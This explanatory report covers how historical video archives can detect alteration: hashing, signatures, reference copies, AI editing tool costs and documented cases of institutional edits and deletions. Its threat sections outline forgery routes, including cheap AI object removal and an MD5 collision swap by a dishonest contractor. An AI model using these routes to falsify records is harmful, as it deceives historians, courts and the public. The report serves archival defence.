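# Protecting historical video archives against undetected alteration

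## What an archive keeps and how footage can be falsified

A video archive is a collection of moving-image recordings that a broadcaster, government body, library or museum keeps for later use. Producers reuse its footage in new programmes, historians and courts use it to check what happened, and most other people see it in short clips on television or online. The recordings count as evidence because viewers assume that nobody has changed them. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a white paper from a working group led by the Library of Congress, calls trust the "essential currency" of libraries, archives and museums. Murray and Sternfeld judge that the public's growing doubt about online media has not yet reached heritage collections, but expect it to if nobody acts.

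An alteration goes undetected if nobody has an earlier record to compare with the changed copy, or if nobody makes the comparison. Suppose a station broadcast a 30-minute news programme in 1989 at 25 frames a second, for a total of 30 × 60 × 25 = 45,000 frames. Decades later, someone removes a person from six seconds of the picture and fills the gap with plausible background. This changes 150 frames, or one in every 300. The running time, the soundtrack and the other 44,850 frames stay the same, so a viewer who does not remember the broadcast has no reason to suspect a change.

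### From tape to clip

The station recorded the programme on analogue videotape, so the archive has to play the tape in real time and digitise the output signal. *Guidelines for the Preservation of Video Recordings* (Fleischhauer and Bradley, 2018) notes that this step changes the picture. Almost all analogue tapes carry brightness and colour in one combined ("composite") signal, while the digital formats that archives use store them as separate components. The conversion is irreversible, so even the best digital copy does not exactly reproduce the signal on the tape.

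For film, the *AMI Digital Asset Specifications*, the New York Public Library's rules for digitising its recordings, call for a scan that captures the frames as still images, at 4K resolution for 35 mm film and 2K for 16 mm. Software then packs the images into a single video file. If a file comes straight from a digital camera and its format looks durable, the archive can keep it without converting it.

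Whatever the route, the archive ends up with a preservation master, the highest-quality copy it keeps and the source of its other copies. Archivists prefer to store it uncompressed or with lossless compression, which shrinks the file without changing any pixels. IASA, the international association of sound and audiovisual archives that published Fleischhauer and Bradley's guidelines, has since put more emphasis on one lossless option, FFV1 video in a Matroska file. Old tapes decay and the machines that can play them grow scarce, so the master may eventually be the only usable version left. Nobody could then check it against the tape to settle a dispute.

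The archive makes working copies from the master, and institutions name these copies differently. NYPL asks for a preservation master, a "mezzanine" file and a service copy of each film recording. The National Archives' *Federal Records Management* guidance for US agencies refers to preservation, duplication and reference copies. *Refining Conversion Contract Specifications* (2011), by FADGI, the group of US federal agencies that writes digitisation guidelines, distinguishes preservation masters from production masters and from copies for access and streaming. "Access copy" can cover any smaller or converted copy that an archive makes for viewing, broadcast or sale.

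The public normally sees only access copies and clips cut from them, often several copies removed from the original. The First World War Poetry Digital Archive's *Battle training* (2024), for instance, is an .mpg clip taken from a VHS copy of a film shot in 1916. Clips of current news can be just as far removed from their source. In *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media Using Open Standards-Based Metadata*, Simmons and Winograd describe a viewer who records a 30-minute evening news programme from the output of a television device, then cuts out 20 seconds and posts them. The recording already lacks any signed record that accompanied the broadcast file. The social media platform then transcodes the clip (converts it to another format or compression) and may also change its resolution and frame rate.

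In the 1989 case, a 20-second clip around the missing person would have 500 frames at the original rate. The edit affects a third of one per cent of the programme but 30 per cent of the clip, and people will argue about the clip without the archive's documentation to help them. Murray and Sternfeld describe records of origin and handling that stay accurate inside the repository but become invisible once copies circulate outside it, where people most often question a recording.

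### Integrity, authenticity and truth

People who call footage "genuine" may be referring to its integrity, authenticity or truth. Integrity means that a recording has not changed since a given moment. Authenticity means that it is what someone says it is, such as a particular programme from a particular station and date. Truth means that what it shows did happen. Archivists usually treat integrity as part of authenticity. The entry for *authenticity* in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, an international archival research project, defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be" and has not been tampered with or corrupted. The distinction is useful because technical checks can show that a file has not changed even when its label is wrong.

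Something like that happened with 18 film stills from Theresienstadt, a ghetto that the Nazis ran in occupied Czechoslovakia. For decades people took them for secret pictures of the inmates' misery. *A False Start*, a journal article on the shoot they came from, shows that they were products of Nazi propaganda and that the cameraman who preserved them had supplied the false story. Because the falsehood was in the label, an archive that checked only the integrity of its scans could have found no change year after year while the wrong caption stayed attached.

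A propaganda film from the same ghetto is authentic but neither complete nor truthful. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt as a Tool of Nazi Propaganda*, a crew shot it there in August and September 1944, and about 23 of its 90 minutes survive. The fragments are what historians take them to be, but the filmmakers staged the productive, pleasant life shown in them. Archival theory can account for the missing footage. InterPARES Trust includes a definition under which an archive must be able to establish whether a record is intact "or, if not, what is missing".

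A pure case of truth without the other two is harder to find, but the British film *The Battle of the Somme* comes close. British soldiers did climb out of their trenches under fire on 1 July 1916, and many of them died, but the film's close-ups of the attack appear to have been shot elsewhere. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the attack footage from the front was too distant or unusable, and the cameraman seems to have gone back to France to re-create the scene at a training school behind the lines. Britain's Imperial War Museums (IWM) now captions a still of the advancing troops as staged. The kind of event was therefore real, but the close-ups do not show it happening, and the online clip of a scene from the film is a copy of a VHS copy.

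Protecting an archive's files does little to establish whether the footage is truthful. If the 1989 newsroom staged an interview, perfect protection would preserve the staged interview. Murray and Sternfeld leave questions of truth to researchers and subject specialists. Simmons and Winograd also separate authenticity from truth. For them, a posted clip can be an authentic representation of a broadcast without matching it bit for bit, and calling it authentic doesn't imply that the broadcast showed what took place in front of the camera.

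An archive can check a file's integrity only against the recording's baseline, which is the earliest trusted record of what it contained. This comparison cannot reveal changes made before the baseline. If someone removes the person from the 1989 programme a year before the archive first records anything about the file, every later check will confirm the altered version.

### Hashes and signatures

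A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given file. An archive can therefore hash its preservation master, keep the hash somewhere safe, and compute it again years later, which archivists call a fixity check. If the hashes match, the file is the same, bit for bit. If they differ, the archive learns that something changed, but not whether a failing disk flipped one bit or a forger erased a person from 150 frames. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can also make the two match again.

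A digital signature links a file to the holder of a particular key. The signer has two linked keys, one secret and one public. Software produces the signature from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. If the archive signs the access copy of its 1989 programme, a viewer can tell that copy from one that an outsider doctored afterwards, even if both look equally convincing. The check also passes if the archive signs an altered version, or if a thief signs one with the archive's stolen key, so how much a valid signature proves about the footage depends on how far the key's holder can be trusted.

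### What AI did to the picture

Generative tools have made "altered" and "unaltered" too coarse to describe edits. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft issued for public comment on 26 August, sorts material by what AI did to its meaningful content.

- AI-assisted material comes from a process that a human directs and in which AI does not intentionally create, remove, replace or substantially alter meaningful content. Correcting exposure, balancing colour and reducing noise are among the examples.
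- AI-modified material still derives substantially from an existing source, but AI has materially changed it by generating, removing, replacing, reconstructing or transforming parts of it.
- AI-generated material owes all or a substantial portion of its meaningful content to AI that worked from prompts, data or other inputs, without an existing source as its main basis.

If a forger used an AI tool to remove a person from the 1989 programme, the result is AI-modified, since the draft's examples of modification include removing an object. A synthetic programme passed off as the 1989 broadcast would be AI-generated.

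The categories do not separate honest work from dishonest work. A conscientious restorer might use AI to fill in a damaged region of a photograph or reconstruct missing audio, and both count as AI-modified. If a forger paints the person out by hand, frame by frame, the result falls outside all three categories but deceives viewers just as well. The word "intentionally" also seems to exclude unintended changes from the AI-modified category. For example, a noise-reduction model may redraw a blurred face in the background without anyone intending it. Under the draft's wording, the result looks like AI-assisted material, although the picture now contains a face that no camera recorded.

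### Five ways to falsify the record

*Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, 2005) lists 13 threats to a digital archive. Most are accidents or wear, such as failing disks, software bugs, obsolete formats and floods. The paper measures harm by how much content an archive loses or how long users wait for it. Falsification is a different kind of harm, because a falsified recording can remain accessible. Still, the list includes attacks from outside, attacks from inside and the failure of the organisation, and deliberate falsification of the 1989 programme could begin with any of these.

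1. An outsider changes a stored file. An intruder gets into the archive's storage and overwrites the preservation master with the version that lacks the person. If the archive keeps its hashes somewhere the intruder cannot reach, the next fixity check fails.
2. An insider changes it. An insider is a person or office with legitimate power to change files, records or signatures. An engineer with that power can replace the master, enter the new hash and log the whole thing as a routine conversion. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that cutting an archive off from outside networks does not remove this threat, and they count people who used to have access as well as those who have it now.
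3. The institution orders the change. A director or a ministry tells the staff to replace the programme, and they do so through the proper channels. The catalogue, the hashes and the signatures then all support the altered version. Contradicting it takes evidence that the institution does not control, such as a viewer's home recording or a hash that someone else has kept since before the order.
4. A fake circulates while the archive's copy stays intact. Someone edits a clip at home and posts it. No fixity check fails, because nothing in the archive has changed, and the archive may not hear of the clip for weeks. It can produce its master, but it still has to persuade people that the master is the version to believe.
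5. Someone deletes the recording. DPC, the Digital Preservation Coalition, makes the point about ransomware that a business can build new services after an attack, whereas an archive that has lost all its content has nothing to recover: "There is just disaster." For a falsifier the loss is convenient, since no original remains to contradict whatever appears next.

The five can also occur in sequence. Someone who deletes the 1989 master and then releases a synthetic programme in its place has carried out a substitution, the replacement of a genuine recording with an altered or invented one, and viewers have nothing to compare it with. A lack of reported problems is poor evidence that an archive is intact. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that institutions typically cover up data losses, and that they themselves could not cite several incidents that practitioners knew of only by word of mouth.

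Insiders and institutions are harder to guard against than outside intruders because they control the archive's usual defences, so strengthening those defences does not stop them.

### Honest changes that look like tampering

Much ordinary archive work would look like forgery to someone who only compared two files. Fleischhauer and Bradley distinguish two kinds of migration. Moving files from an old storage tape to a new one leaves the bits, and therefore the hash, unchanged. Converting a recording from an obsolete format to a current one changes both, even if every pixel stays the same.

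Other changes discard information. Fleischhauer and Bradley accept that an archive may choose not to copy all the time code (the running clock that labels each frame) from an old tape, or may mix four soundtracks down to stereo. They leave these decisions to the archivist, who should consider likely users, including researchers who want to trace footage back to an earlier source. Such changes can destroy evidence, since a break in the time code might have been the only clue to an edit.

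Restoration goes further, because it aims to change what people see and hear. EAI, a New York organisation that preserves video art, distinguishes restoring the tape from restoring the information on it. Treating a sticky tape so that it will play again does not change the recorded picture. Removing scratches, dropouts or hiss requires deciding which marks were part of the programme and which came from ageing, and software that removes a speck can also remove a distant figure.

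Some differences between copies come from the producers rather than from tampering. A programme may exist in short and long versions, or in several languages, and a person who appears in one version may be missing from another. The US rule in eCFR's *What are special considerations in the maintenance of audiovisual records* requires federal agencies to keep an unaltered copy of each version and to protect recordings from accidental or deliberate alteration or erasure. Without such copies, an archive could struggle to show that a difference dates from the original edit.

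*Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records*, an article in *Archivaria*, offers a test that suits these cases. The test is whether anyone has altered a record since its creation and, if so, whether the alteration changed the record's essential character. Digitising the 1989 tape passes, although it changes the colour signal in all 45,000 frames. Removing the person changes only 150 frames but fails, at least if it matters who was there. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its seriousness, and a plain hash does not measure either one.

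## Who alters footage, and what it now costs

Before generative tools, removing the person from the 1989 programme would have required a visual-effects artist to cut out the figure and paint in the missing background, frame by frame. A commercial AI service now charges about two dollars to alter those six seconds. Broadcasters and governments were altering and deleting recordings long before such services existed, mostly with ordinary software, and their cases are the best available guide to how such changes are discovered.

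### The price of six seconds

Runway, a US company that sells AI video tools, released its editing model Aleph 2.0 in May 2026. According to Runway's *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (2026), the model edits clips of up to 30 seconds at 1080p, a much higher resolution than 1989 television. Runway gives "a stray person or car crossing through the background" as an example of what customers might remove. It also promises that the model leaves the rest of the picture "just as it was", which can only mean that the rest looks the same to a viewer, since the service returns a new file.

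In late November 2026, Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* listed Aleph 2.0 at 28 credits per second of video, with credits at one cent each. The six-second edit therefore costs 6 × 28 × $0.01 = $1.68, or $1.98 in ProRes, a file format that professional editors use. Runway resells competing models too, along with tools that alter a speaker's face and voice. At its published rates, before tax, six seconds cost:

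| Model | Use | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 (Google) | Editing existing video at 1080p | $0.66 |
| Aleph 2.0 (Runway) | Editing existing video at 1080p | $1.68 |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | Editing existing video at 1080p | $1.70 |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | Editing existing video at 1080p | $6.12 |
| Act-Two (Runway) | Transferring an actor's expressions and lip movements to another face | $0.30 |
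| Multilingual speech-to-speech v2 (ElevenLabs) | Converting one voice into another | $0.02 |

Each price covers one attempt, so ten attempts with Aleph 2.0 would cost $16.80. Changing the newsreader's words instead of who is in the shot would cost even less in fees. These prices don't measure how convincing the result would be, and a voice that matches the sound of a 1989 studio is harder to produce than a clean modern one.

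Replacing the whole 30-minute programme would cost $180 in fees at Google's rate for generating new 1080p video. But the model produces at most 15 seconds at a time, so the forger would have to keep the studio, the faces and the light consistent across at least 120 clips. Most of the cost would be labour.

Reliable prices for making the six-second edit by hand are hard to find. Mixpeek's *Netflix Just Killed Rotoscoping with VOID (Open Source, 5B Params)* (2026), a software company's promotional video, puts rotoscoping, which means tracing a figure in every frame to separate it from the background, at $10 a frame. At that rate the edit's 150 frames would cost $1,500, nearly 900 times the Aleph price. Sacra's *Charging for outcomes not compute*, a piece of investor research, gives a smaller drop, from hundreds of dollars per effects shot to roughly tens. Neither figure comes from a survey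 of what effects companies charge. Sacra's is probably nearer the real saving, because the per-second fee doesn't cover the time spent choosing between attempts and fitting the result back into the programme.

Even $1,500 would not have stopped a ministry or a determined private forger, so the number of people who have to know about the edit may matter more than the price. An effects artist who painted the person out in 1995 could talk about it later, but an archive employee with a Runway account can make the edit alone. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer also leaves no order or payment record with a video service.

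### What the tools leave behind

In April 2026, researchers at Netflix and at INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, released one such model, which INSAIT describes as open source. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier tools could fill in the background behind a removed person but struggled when that person had touched or moved something. For example, if an editor removes a child who catches a ball, the ball should keep flying.

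The user of VOID clicks on the object to remove. An AI model that interprets images and text predicts what else in the scene would have happened differently without it, and where. The system then divides each frame into four kinds of region: the object, the areas its absence would affect, the overlap between the two, and everything that should stay the same. A video generator uses this map to redraw the scene. If objects have to move along new paths, it makes a second pass to keep them from bending or stretching.

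Motamed and colleagues showed 25 people the results of seven systems, five scenes each, and asked which version looked most like what should have happened. The participants chose VOID 64.8 per cent of the time and Runway's Aleph 18.4 per cent. The comparison predates Aleph 2.0. The participants had the original video in front of them and were picking the best of seven known edits, so the study does not measure how many viewers would notice an edit they had not been told about.

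Other tests suggest that removing a person is easier than removing the traces they leave, such as shadows and reflections. For *BeyondMasks*, Ekin, Sanli and colleagues (2026) assembled 180 pairs of videos, each showing the same scene with and without an object. Half were real recordings from a fixed tripod. The team ran ten removal methods on them, though not VOID or Aleph 2.0, and had an AI model grade the results. The best method, EffectErase, scored 4.0 for removing the object and 3.2 for removing its traces. The AI's grades for traces correlated fairly well with those of human raters (0.73, compared with 0.79 among the raters themselves). Across the six strongest methods, steam and physical disturbances such as footprints were harder to remove than shadows.

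Newer tools can erase some of an object's visible effects on its surroundings along with the object itself. *DualEraser* (2026) presents a method that also removes cast shadows, mirror images and reflections in water. In one of its published failures, however, a child is removed but a basketball keeps moving as if the child were still playing with it.

The difficulty of the 1989 edit therefore depends on what the person was doing. Someone who sat still at the back of a press conference leaves little to clean up. If the person shook a minister's hand, the minister's arm would have to move differently too. The videos in BeyondMasks average about 5.5 seconds, close to the length of the edit, but they are modern and clean. None of these tests measured whether a filled-in area matches the noise and smeared colour of 1980s videotape. A soft, noisy picture could expose a patch that is too clean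 or hide small mistakes.

### Changes that institutions ordered

Of the five ways to falsify the record, alteration ordered by the institution itself has left the clearest examples. On 7 December 2013, North Korean state television repeated a documentary about Kim Jong Un's visits to military units. Kim's uncle Jang Song Thaek, until then the country's second most powerful official, had appeared throughout the version that aired on 28 October but was cut from the repeat. A South Korean official put the number of missing scenes at 17, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2013). The title and narration were unchanged. Parts of Jang's arm, chest and abdomen were still visible in one shot, which suggests that the editors cropped the picture rather than painting him out.

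The alteration could be detected because the station had already broadcast the documentary nine times in October, and South Korea's government watches the North's propaganda closely. Daily NK later reported that Jang's wife, Kim Kyong Hui, also seemed to have been removed from a documentary that had first aired with her in it. Both cases concern the broadcast versions, and the station may still have the unaltered originals.

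In May 2021 Radio Television Hong Kong (RTHK), the city's government-owned broadcaster, removed the closing segment, about a long-distance run that marks the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, from an episode of *LegCo Review*. RTHK announced the cut in a press release quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2021) and gave two reasons: the item was irrelevant to the legislature's business, and the producers had not sought approval. It said that it would delete the clip from "the programme archive and online version".

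This case comes closer than the others to an edit inside an archive, but it was a plain cut and the broadcaster announced it. "Programme archive" may also mean the public catalogue of past episodes rather than the stored master. Even if the broadcaster had said nothing, viewers of the original Friday broadcast could have noticed that the later version was shorter.

The US National Archives blurred words on four protest signs, including President Trump's name, in a photograph of the 2017 Women's March displayed outside an exhibition on women's suffrage. The photograph was not one of the agency's records, and the National Archives (2020) explained in its apology that it had licensed the image commercially as a promotional graphic. Staff had wanted to avoid accusations of partisanship and keep the display suitable for families. The head of the agency wrote that nobody outside it had directed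 the decision.

Joe Heim, a *Washington Post* reporter, noticed the blurred signs during a visit. According to BuzzFeed News' *The National Archives Has Apologized For Altering A Photo*, he compared the display with the original by a Getty Images photographer. The agency removed the display and later put up the unaltered photograph. It could have argued that no record had changed, but it accepted that an archive must show materials unaltered "whether they are ours or not". That seems right in practice, since a visitor in a museum lobby cannot tell a promotional copy from a record.

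### Deletion, and what it did to the Epstein footage

RTHK also deleted recordings in bulk. On 3 May 2021 it began removing programmes more than a year old from its YouTube channel and Facebook page. A spokesperson told Hong Kong Free Press (2021) that this brought the accounts into line with the station's website, which offered only the past 12 months of programmes. The deleted programmes included award-winning investigations with more than a million views, according to Freedom House's *The Gutting of Hong Kong’s Public Broadcaster*. Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong station deletes thousands of shows* describes later deletions from the station's podcast site, including every episode of the satirical programme *Headliner*.

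Viewers expected the first deletions and hurried to save copies. China Unofficial Archives, an independent collection, has since put hundreds of hours of the deleted programmes on the Internet Archive. RTHK may still have its master recordings. If it ever reissued an altered version of one of these programmes, the volunteers' copies would be important evidence of the change, but the station could dispute where they came from.

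Wholesale deletion can also hide its target, because readers learn much less about the motive than they would if only one article were missing. Jones (2013) reported in *North Korea is deleting history* that North Korea's state media first removed a few hundred online articles that mentioned Jang, then removed everything published up to October 2013, which came to tens of thousands of articles.

A deleted master recording made routine processing look like a cover-up in the case of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in a Manhattan jail in August 2019. In July 2025 the FBI released 11 hours of the jail's surveillance video, which its deputy director called "raw". Viewers noticed that the on-screen clock jumped from about 11:59 p.m. to midnight. Forensic experts working with the magazine *Wired* examined the metadata, which records how a file was made. According to The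 Independent, they concluded that someone had modified the video, most likely in the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro, and had saved it at least four times within 23 minutes.

Attorney General Pam Bondi attributed the gap in the Epstein jail video to a nightly reset of the jail's recorder. FBI documents published later, described in CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved*, trace it instead to how the footage was copied. In 2024 the FBI had authorised the destruction of its master recording as "no longer pertinent" to a closed case. When the Justice Department wanted the footage in 2025, an agent found another copy on a recorder of the type the jail had used and re-recorded it from the screen, missing 62 seconds between two files. A specialist converted the result, trimmed some surplus recording in Premiere and joined the parts. The FBI also corrected the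 aspect ratio.

Congress published a version with the missing minute in September 2025, and nothing unusual happens during that minute. But this version could not fully replace the master. CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows* notes that it lacked metadata that would help confirm it was a direct export. It also ran at 4 frames a second instead of 29.97 and had a far lower resolution than the FBI's version.

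The metadata correctly showed that someone had processed the video, but not why. With an intact master and a hash of it from 2019, the FBI could have shown within hours what was missing and supplied it. Nothing in the documents indicates that anyone falsified what the camera recorded, but the description of the video as "raw" was false, and so was an explanation that the FBI's own specialist had been unable to test.

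### Misleading versions in circulation

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph in which Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested over a protest at a Minnesota church, appeared to be sobbing. About half an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same photograph, but in her version Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) traced both versions with image search tools and found no earlier appearance of the crying one. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present at the arrest, said she had been calm. The next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

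The Intercept also ran the picture through SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden marks that its AI tools leave in images. The first check indicated that Google's AI had altered the photograph, but a later one classed it as authentic. The original was already public, so the alteration was clear despite the conflicting results. The White House did not present the episode as a mistake, and a spokesperson wrote that "the memes will continue". Its accounts had posted many AI-generated images before, often cartoonlike ones. According to a second report in Fortune (2026), this one caused more alarm because it was realistic. Although it is a still rather than a video, it shows a government publishing a convincing alteration of a real event while the original was easy to find online.

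The BBC's misleading edit of a Trump speech needed no AI. In an episode of *Panorama* broadcast on 28 October 2024, the production company October Films joined a line about walking to the Capitol to words he spoke more than 50 minutes later. The edit made Trump seem to promise, in a single statement, that he would go there with his supporters and that they would "fight like hell" (informitv, 2025). The BBC's chairman called it an "error of judgment", DW reported. The BBC apologised but rejected Trump's claim of defamation (Michigan Public, *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech*, 2025). Trump sued for $10 billion, and in November 2026 a judge dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed (ABC News, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026).

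Like the White House photograph, the splice is a fake that circulated while its source stayed intact, but here an established broadcaster released the misleading version. The BBC's archive has to preserve the bad edit because the episode as broadcast is now evidence in a lawsuit. Quietly correcting the master would represent the speech more accurately but falsify the record of what the BBC aired.

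### Why the known cases are the easy ones

Almost all of these changes became known because someone outside the responsible office had an earlier or fuller copy. That copy was the October broadcast in Jang's case and the Getty photograph in the case of the Women's March. Metadata mattered mainly in the Epstein case. Levy Armstrong's lawyer was a useful witness, but without Noem's post and the later video, the lawyer's account would have been the only evidence against the official picture.

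A second copy can reveal an alteration only if someone compares the two. Heim happened to visit the museum and look closely at the signs. Trump's speech was public from the day he gave it, but the BBC apologised more than a year after the *Panorama* broadcast. For the 1989 programme, the second copy would be a viewer's VHS recording. Someone would have to know the tape existed, find a machine to play it, and check the right six seconds of a 30-minute programme that nobody had questioned.

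None of these incidents involved a generative edit to an archive's own preservation master, an outside intruder, or an employee acting alone in secret. They are well-publicised cases rather than the result of a systematic survey, so examples may be on record somewhere. But even if a thorough search found none, that would be weak evidence that such alterations have not happened.

How strongly the absence of known cases counts against hidden edits depends on how likely each edit is to be exposed. Suppose that *k* archives have each suffered one hidden edit, and that each edit has an independent probability *d* of becoming public. The chance that the public knows of none is (1 − *d*)^*k*. With ten edits and a 50 per cent chance of exposure for each, that chance is about 0.1 per cent, so hearing of none would be a good reason to doubt that there had been ten. If the chance of exposure is only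 5 per cent, it is about 60 per cent, and hearing of none would be unsurprising whether or not the edits had happened.

Nobody has measured *d*, but it is probably low for an edit like the one to the 1989 programme, in an archive with no early hash. If the archive did discover the change, it might not disclose it, as Rosenthal and colleagues say institutions typically keep quiet about data losses. Edits made with VOID and Aleph 2.0 may also not have been discovered yet, because both tools date from 2026 and an archive may not open a given master for years.

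## Fixing a reference copy and hashing it

An archive can make a hidden edit much easier to expose by recording what a programme contained before anyone has a reason to change it. It chooses one copy as the reference, digitises it without loss and computes hashes from the file.

### Choosing the source and keeping it

Suppose the archive holds the 1989 programme as the tape that the station played on air, a dub that a producer made for a colleague, and an undocumented digital file from 2009. The broadcast tape is a better reference than the file because it is closest to what viewers saw and the station's labels and logs tie it to a date. This holds even though the file is easier to use and may look better if someone cleaned up the picture. The archive should play both tapes before hashing anything. They have had separate histories since 1989, so if a person appears on only one of them, someone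 has to explain the difference first.

Some programmes arrive as files and have no tape original. Australia's National Film and Sound Archive (NFSA, 2024) preserves the files it acquires in the format it received them in. When it converts one of its own files from an obsolete format, it keeps the old file permanently.

The archive should also keep the 1989 tape after digitising it. An intruder on the archive's network cannot edit the tape, and it predates any hash. But it may not stay playable for long. *Open reel to open source*, the British Film Institute's account of its project to digitise 100,000 works from videotape, quotes a 2018 warning not to expect "affordable or even unaffordable digitisation beyond the next decade".

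An archive cannot verify a file's hash by transferring the tape again, even if the tape is in good condition. Each playing produces slightly different noise, so two transfers of the same tape give files with different hashes. An archive that doubts its file can still play the tape again and compare the pictures.

### Digitising without loss

Indiana University's *Encoding and Wrapper Decisions and Implementation for Video Preservation Master Files* (2017) found no consensus on the best format for a video master. Institutions were choosing between uncompressed video, lossless JPEG 2000 and FFV1, a free lossless compression method. FFV1 has since become more widely used, usually inside a Matroska file, which holds the picture, the sound and any attached documents. When IASA revised its guidelines in 2019, it described this combination as very popular in memory institutions and noted little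 adoption of the published specification for JPEG 2000.

At 720 × 576 pixels, the usual size for digitised European television, half an hour of uncompressed 10-bit video takes up about 50 gigabytes. BFI puts the saving from FFV1 at around half, while Preservation Matters (2017), a blog that summarised Indiana's study, puts it at roughly 65 per cent. The 1989 programme would therefore need between 17 and 25 gigabytes, with no loss from the digitised signal.

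The operator should write down the tape's number, the player and its settings, the capture software and its version, the date, any cleaning and any faults in the picture. NYPL requires one metadata file per media file. If the operator noted a dropout 12 minutes into the programme, a later viewer who sees a streak there has an ordinary explanation for it. Such a log could have prevented much of the speculation about the Epstein jail video.

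In its 2025 guide to quality control, the Preservation & Migration Commission of FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives, warns that migration is typically done only once, so an unnoticed fault does irreversible damage.

### Hashing at once and recording the event

If an operator digitises the tape on Monday and the archive hashes the file on Friday, an edit on Wednesday becomes part of the baseline. It is therefore safest to compute the hash straight after capture, on the same computer, before the file goes to a server or a courier. In *Checking Your Digital Content*, De Stefano, Fleischhauer and colleagues (2014) likewise advise archives to record a hash as early as possible, and ideally to get one from whoever supplies the file. Their guidance comes from the National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a mainly US consortium of libraries, archives and other institutions.

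Suppliers often send no hash. In the NDSA's *2017 Fixity Survey Report*, Barsness, Collie and colleagues (2018) found that digitisation companies sometimes provided hashes under contract but donors seldom did.

The archive then records the transfer in its preservation metadata. PREMIS, the international standard for this metadata, describes objects (such as files), events (what happened to them) and agents (the people, organisations and software involved). For the 1989 programme, the archive would link the tape to the new file through a dated digitisation event, list the operator and the capture software as agents, and store the hash with the name of the hashing method.

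PREMIS defines fixity information as a way to verify whether someone has altered an object "in an undocumented or unauthorized way". A replacement would pass that test if a director ordered it and staff logged it, so the archive should never overwrite the earlier entries.

In the 2017 survey, 54 of 74 institutions recorded hashes in databases or logs, 39 in metadata records and 32 alongside the content, and many kept them in more than one place. A hash stored beside the video is convenient when the file moves, but someone who can overwrite the video can usually overwrite the hash too. The archive needs at least one more copy of the hash on a system that different people administer, and preferably another outside the institution.

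### One hash or 45,000

A hash of the whole 1989 master cannot show where in the programme a change is, so the archive needs hashes of smaller pieces.

BFI uses FFmpeg, a free video toolkit, to write a text file with one hash for each frame of picture or sound. For the 1989 programme, the picture alone gives 45,000 lines, which take up only a few megabytes. If the edit begins exactly 12 minutes in, the first altered frame is number 12 × 60 × 25 = 18,000, counting from zero, and the last is 18,149. Comparing the old and new lists picks out those 150 lines, so an archivist can go straight to the altered six seconds.

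A list of frame hashes can show where a recording was altered only if the forger puts the edited seconds back into an otherwise untouched recording. If the forger exports the whole programme from an editing program with lossy compression, nearly every frame changes, and the list is no more useful than the file hash. After a plain cut, the later frames change position but keep the same hashes, so the archive should compare the sequence of hashes and ignore the times.

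Because the hashes come from the decoded picture, BFI also uses them to confirm that a lossless conversion changed nothing. Its contractors send one list of hashes for the uncompressed video and one for the FFV1 file, and BFI checks that the two match. The archive can recompute the FFV1 list, but if it never received the uncompressed video, it has to trust the contractor's list for that version.

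FFV1 files already contain a small checksum for each frame, which helps to locate damage. These checksums do not protect against forgery, because the software that encodes a forged frame also gives it a valid checksum. Used with the archive's own list of hashes, however, they can help distinguish damage from alteration. If a frame fails both checks, the likely cause is a bad disk or an interrupted transfer. If 150 consecutive frames pass their internal checks but do not match the archive's list, someone has probably re-encoded them.

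In 2017, only eight of the 72 institutions that answered the question hashed parts of files, all of them for audio or video, while 66 hashed whole files. An archive can do both with little extra work, and it should also hash the frame list so that any change to the list can be detected.

### MD5 and the forger who plans ahead

The per-frame hashes at BFI use MD5, an older method that produces 128 bits. MD5 was also the most common choice in the 2017 survey. Of 71 institutions, 58 used MD5 and 34 used SHA-256, with some using both. Mitcham (2021), writing for the Digital Preservation Coalition, reported that MD5 was still the most common in the 2021 survey.

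MD5 is good at detecting accidental damage. The chance that random damage leaves the hash unchanged is about one in 2^128, or one in 340 trillion trillion trillion. MD5 is much weaker against a forger, and the Academy Digital Preservation Forum's *Digest Hashing Algorithm* refers to its "extensive vulnerabilities". The best known is that an attacker can prepare two different files with the same hash.

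The attack requires control over both files. A dishonest digitisation contractor could make two versions of the 1989 programme, one with the person and one without, and add a short block of specially computed data to each so that both have the same MD5 hash. The contractor would deliver the genuine version for the archive to hash, and an accomplice could swap in the other version years later without failing any MD5 check. An outsider would have to make a file that matches a hash the archive has already recorded, which is far harder, and no practical method is publicly known. MD5's weakness therefore mainly helps people who handle the recording before the archive does.

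SHA-256 protects against this weakness in MD5 but takes more processing. De Stefano and colleagues recommend it where security matters, and FFmpeg can also use it for lists of frame hashes. An archive with years of MD5 records should keep them. It can check each file against its old MD5 hash, compute a SHA-256 hash during the same reading, and log both with the date. A matching MD5 hash is still evidence that the file didn't change in earlier years, unless someone prepared two files with the same MD5 hash and swapped them.

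### Restored and enhanced copies

A hash cannot distinguish restoration from forgery, so the archive has to keep restored copies separate from the reference. Library and Archives Canada's *Preservation file formats* defines a preservation file as one that captures the original "without enhancement or alteration". NFSA scans small-gauge film this way, capturing the frame lines and part of the perforations and applying no colour profile. Staff crop the picture and correct its colour only in the broadcast copy.

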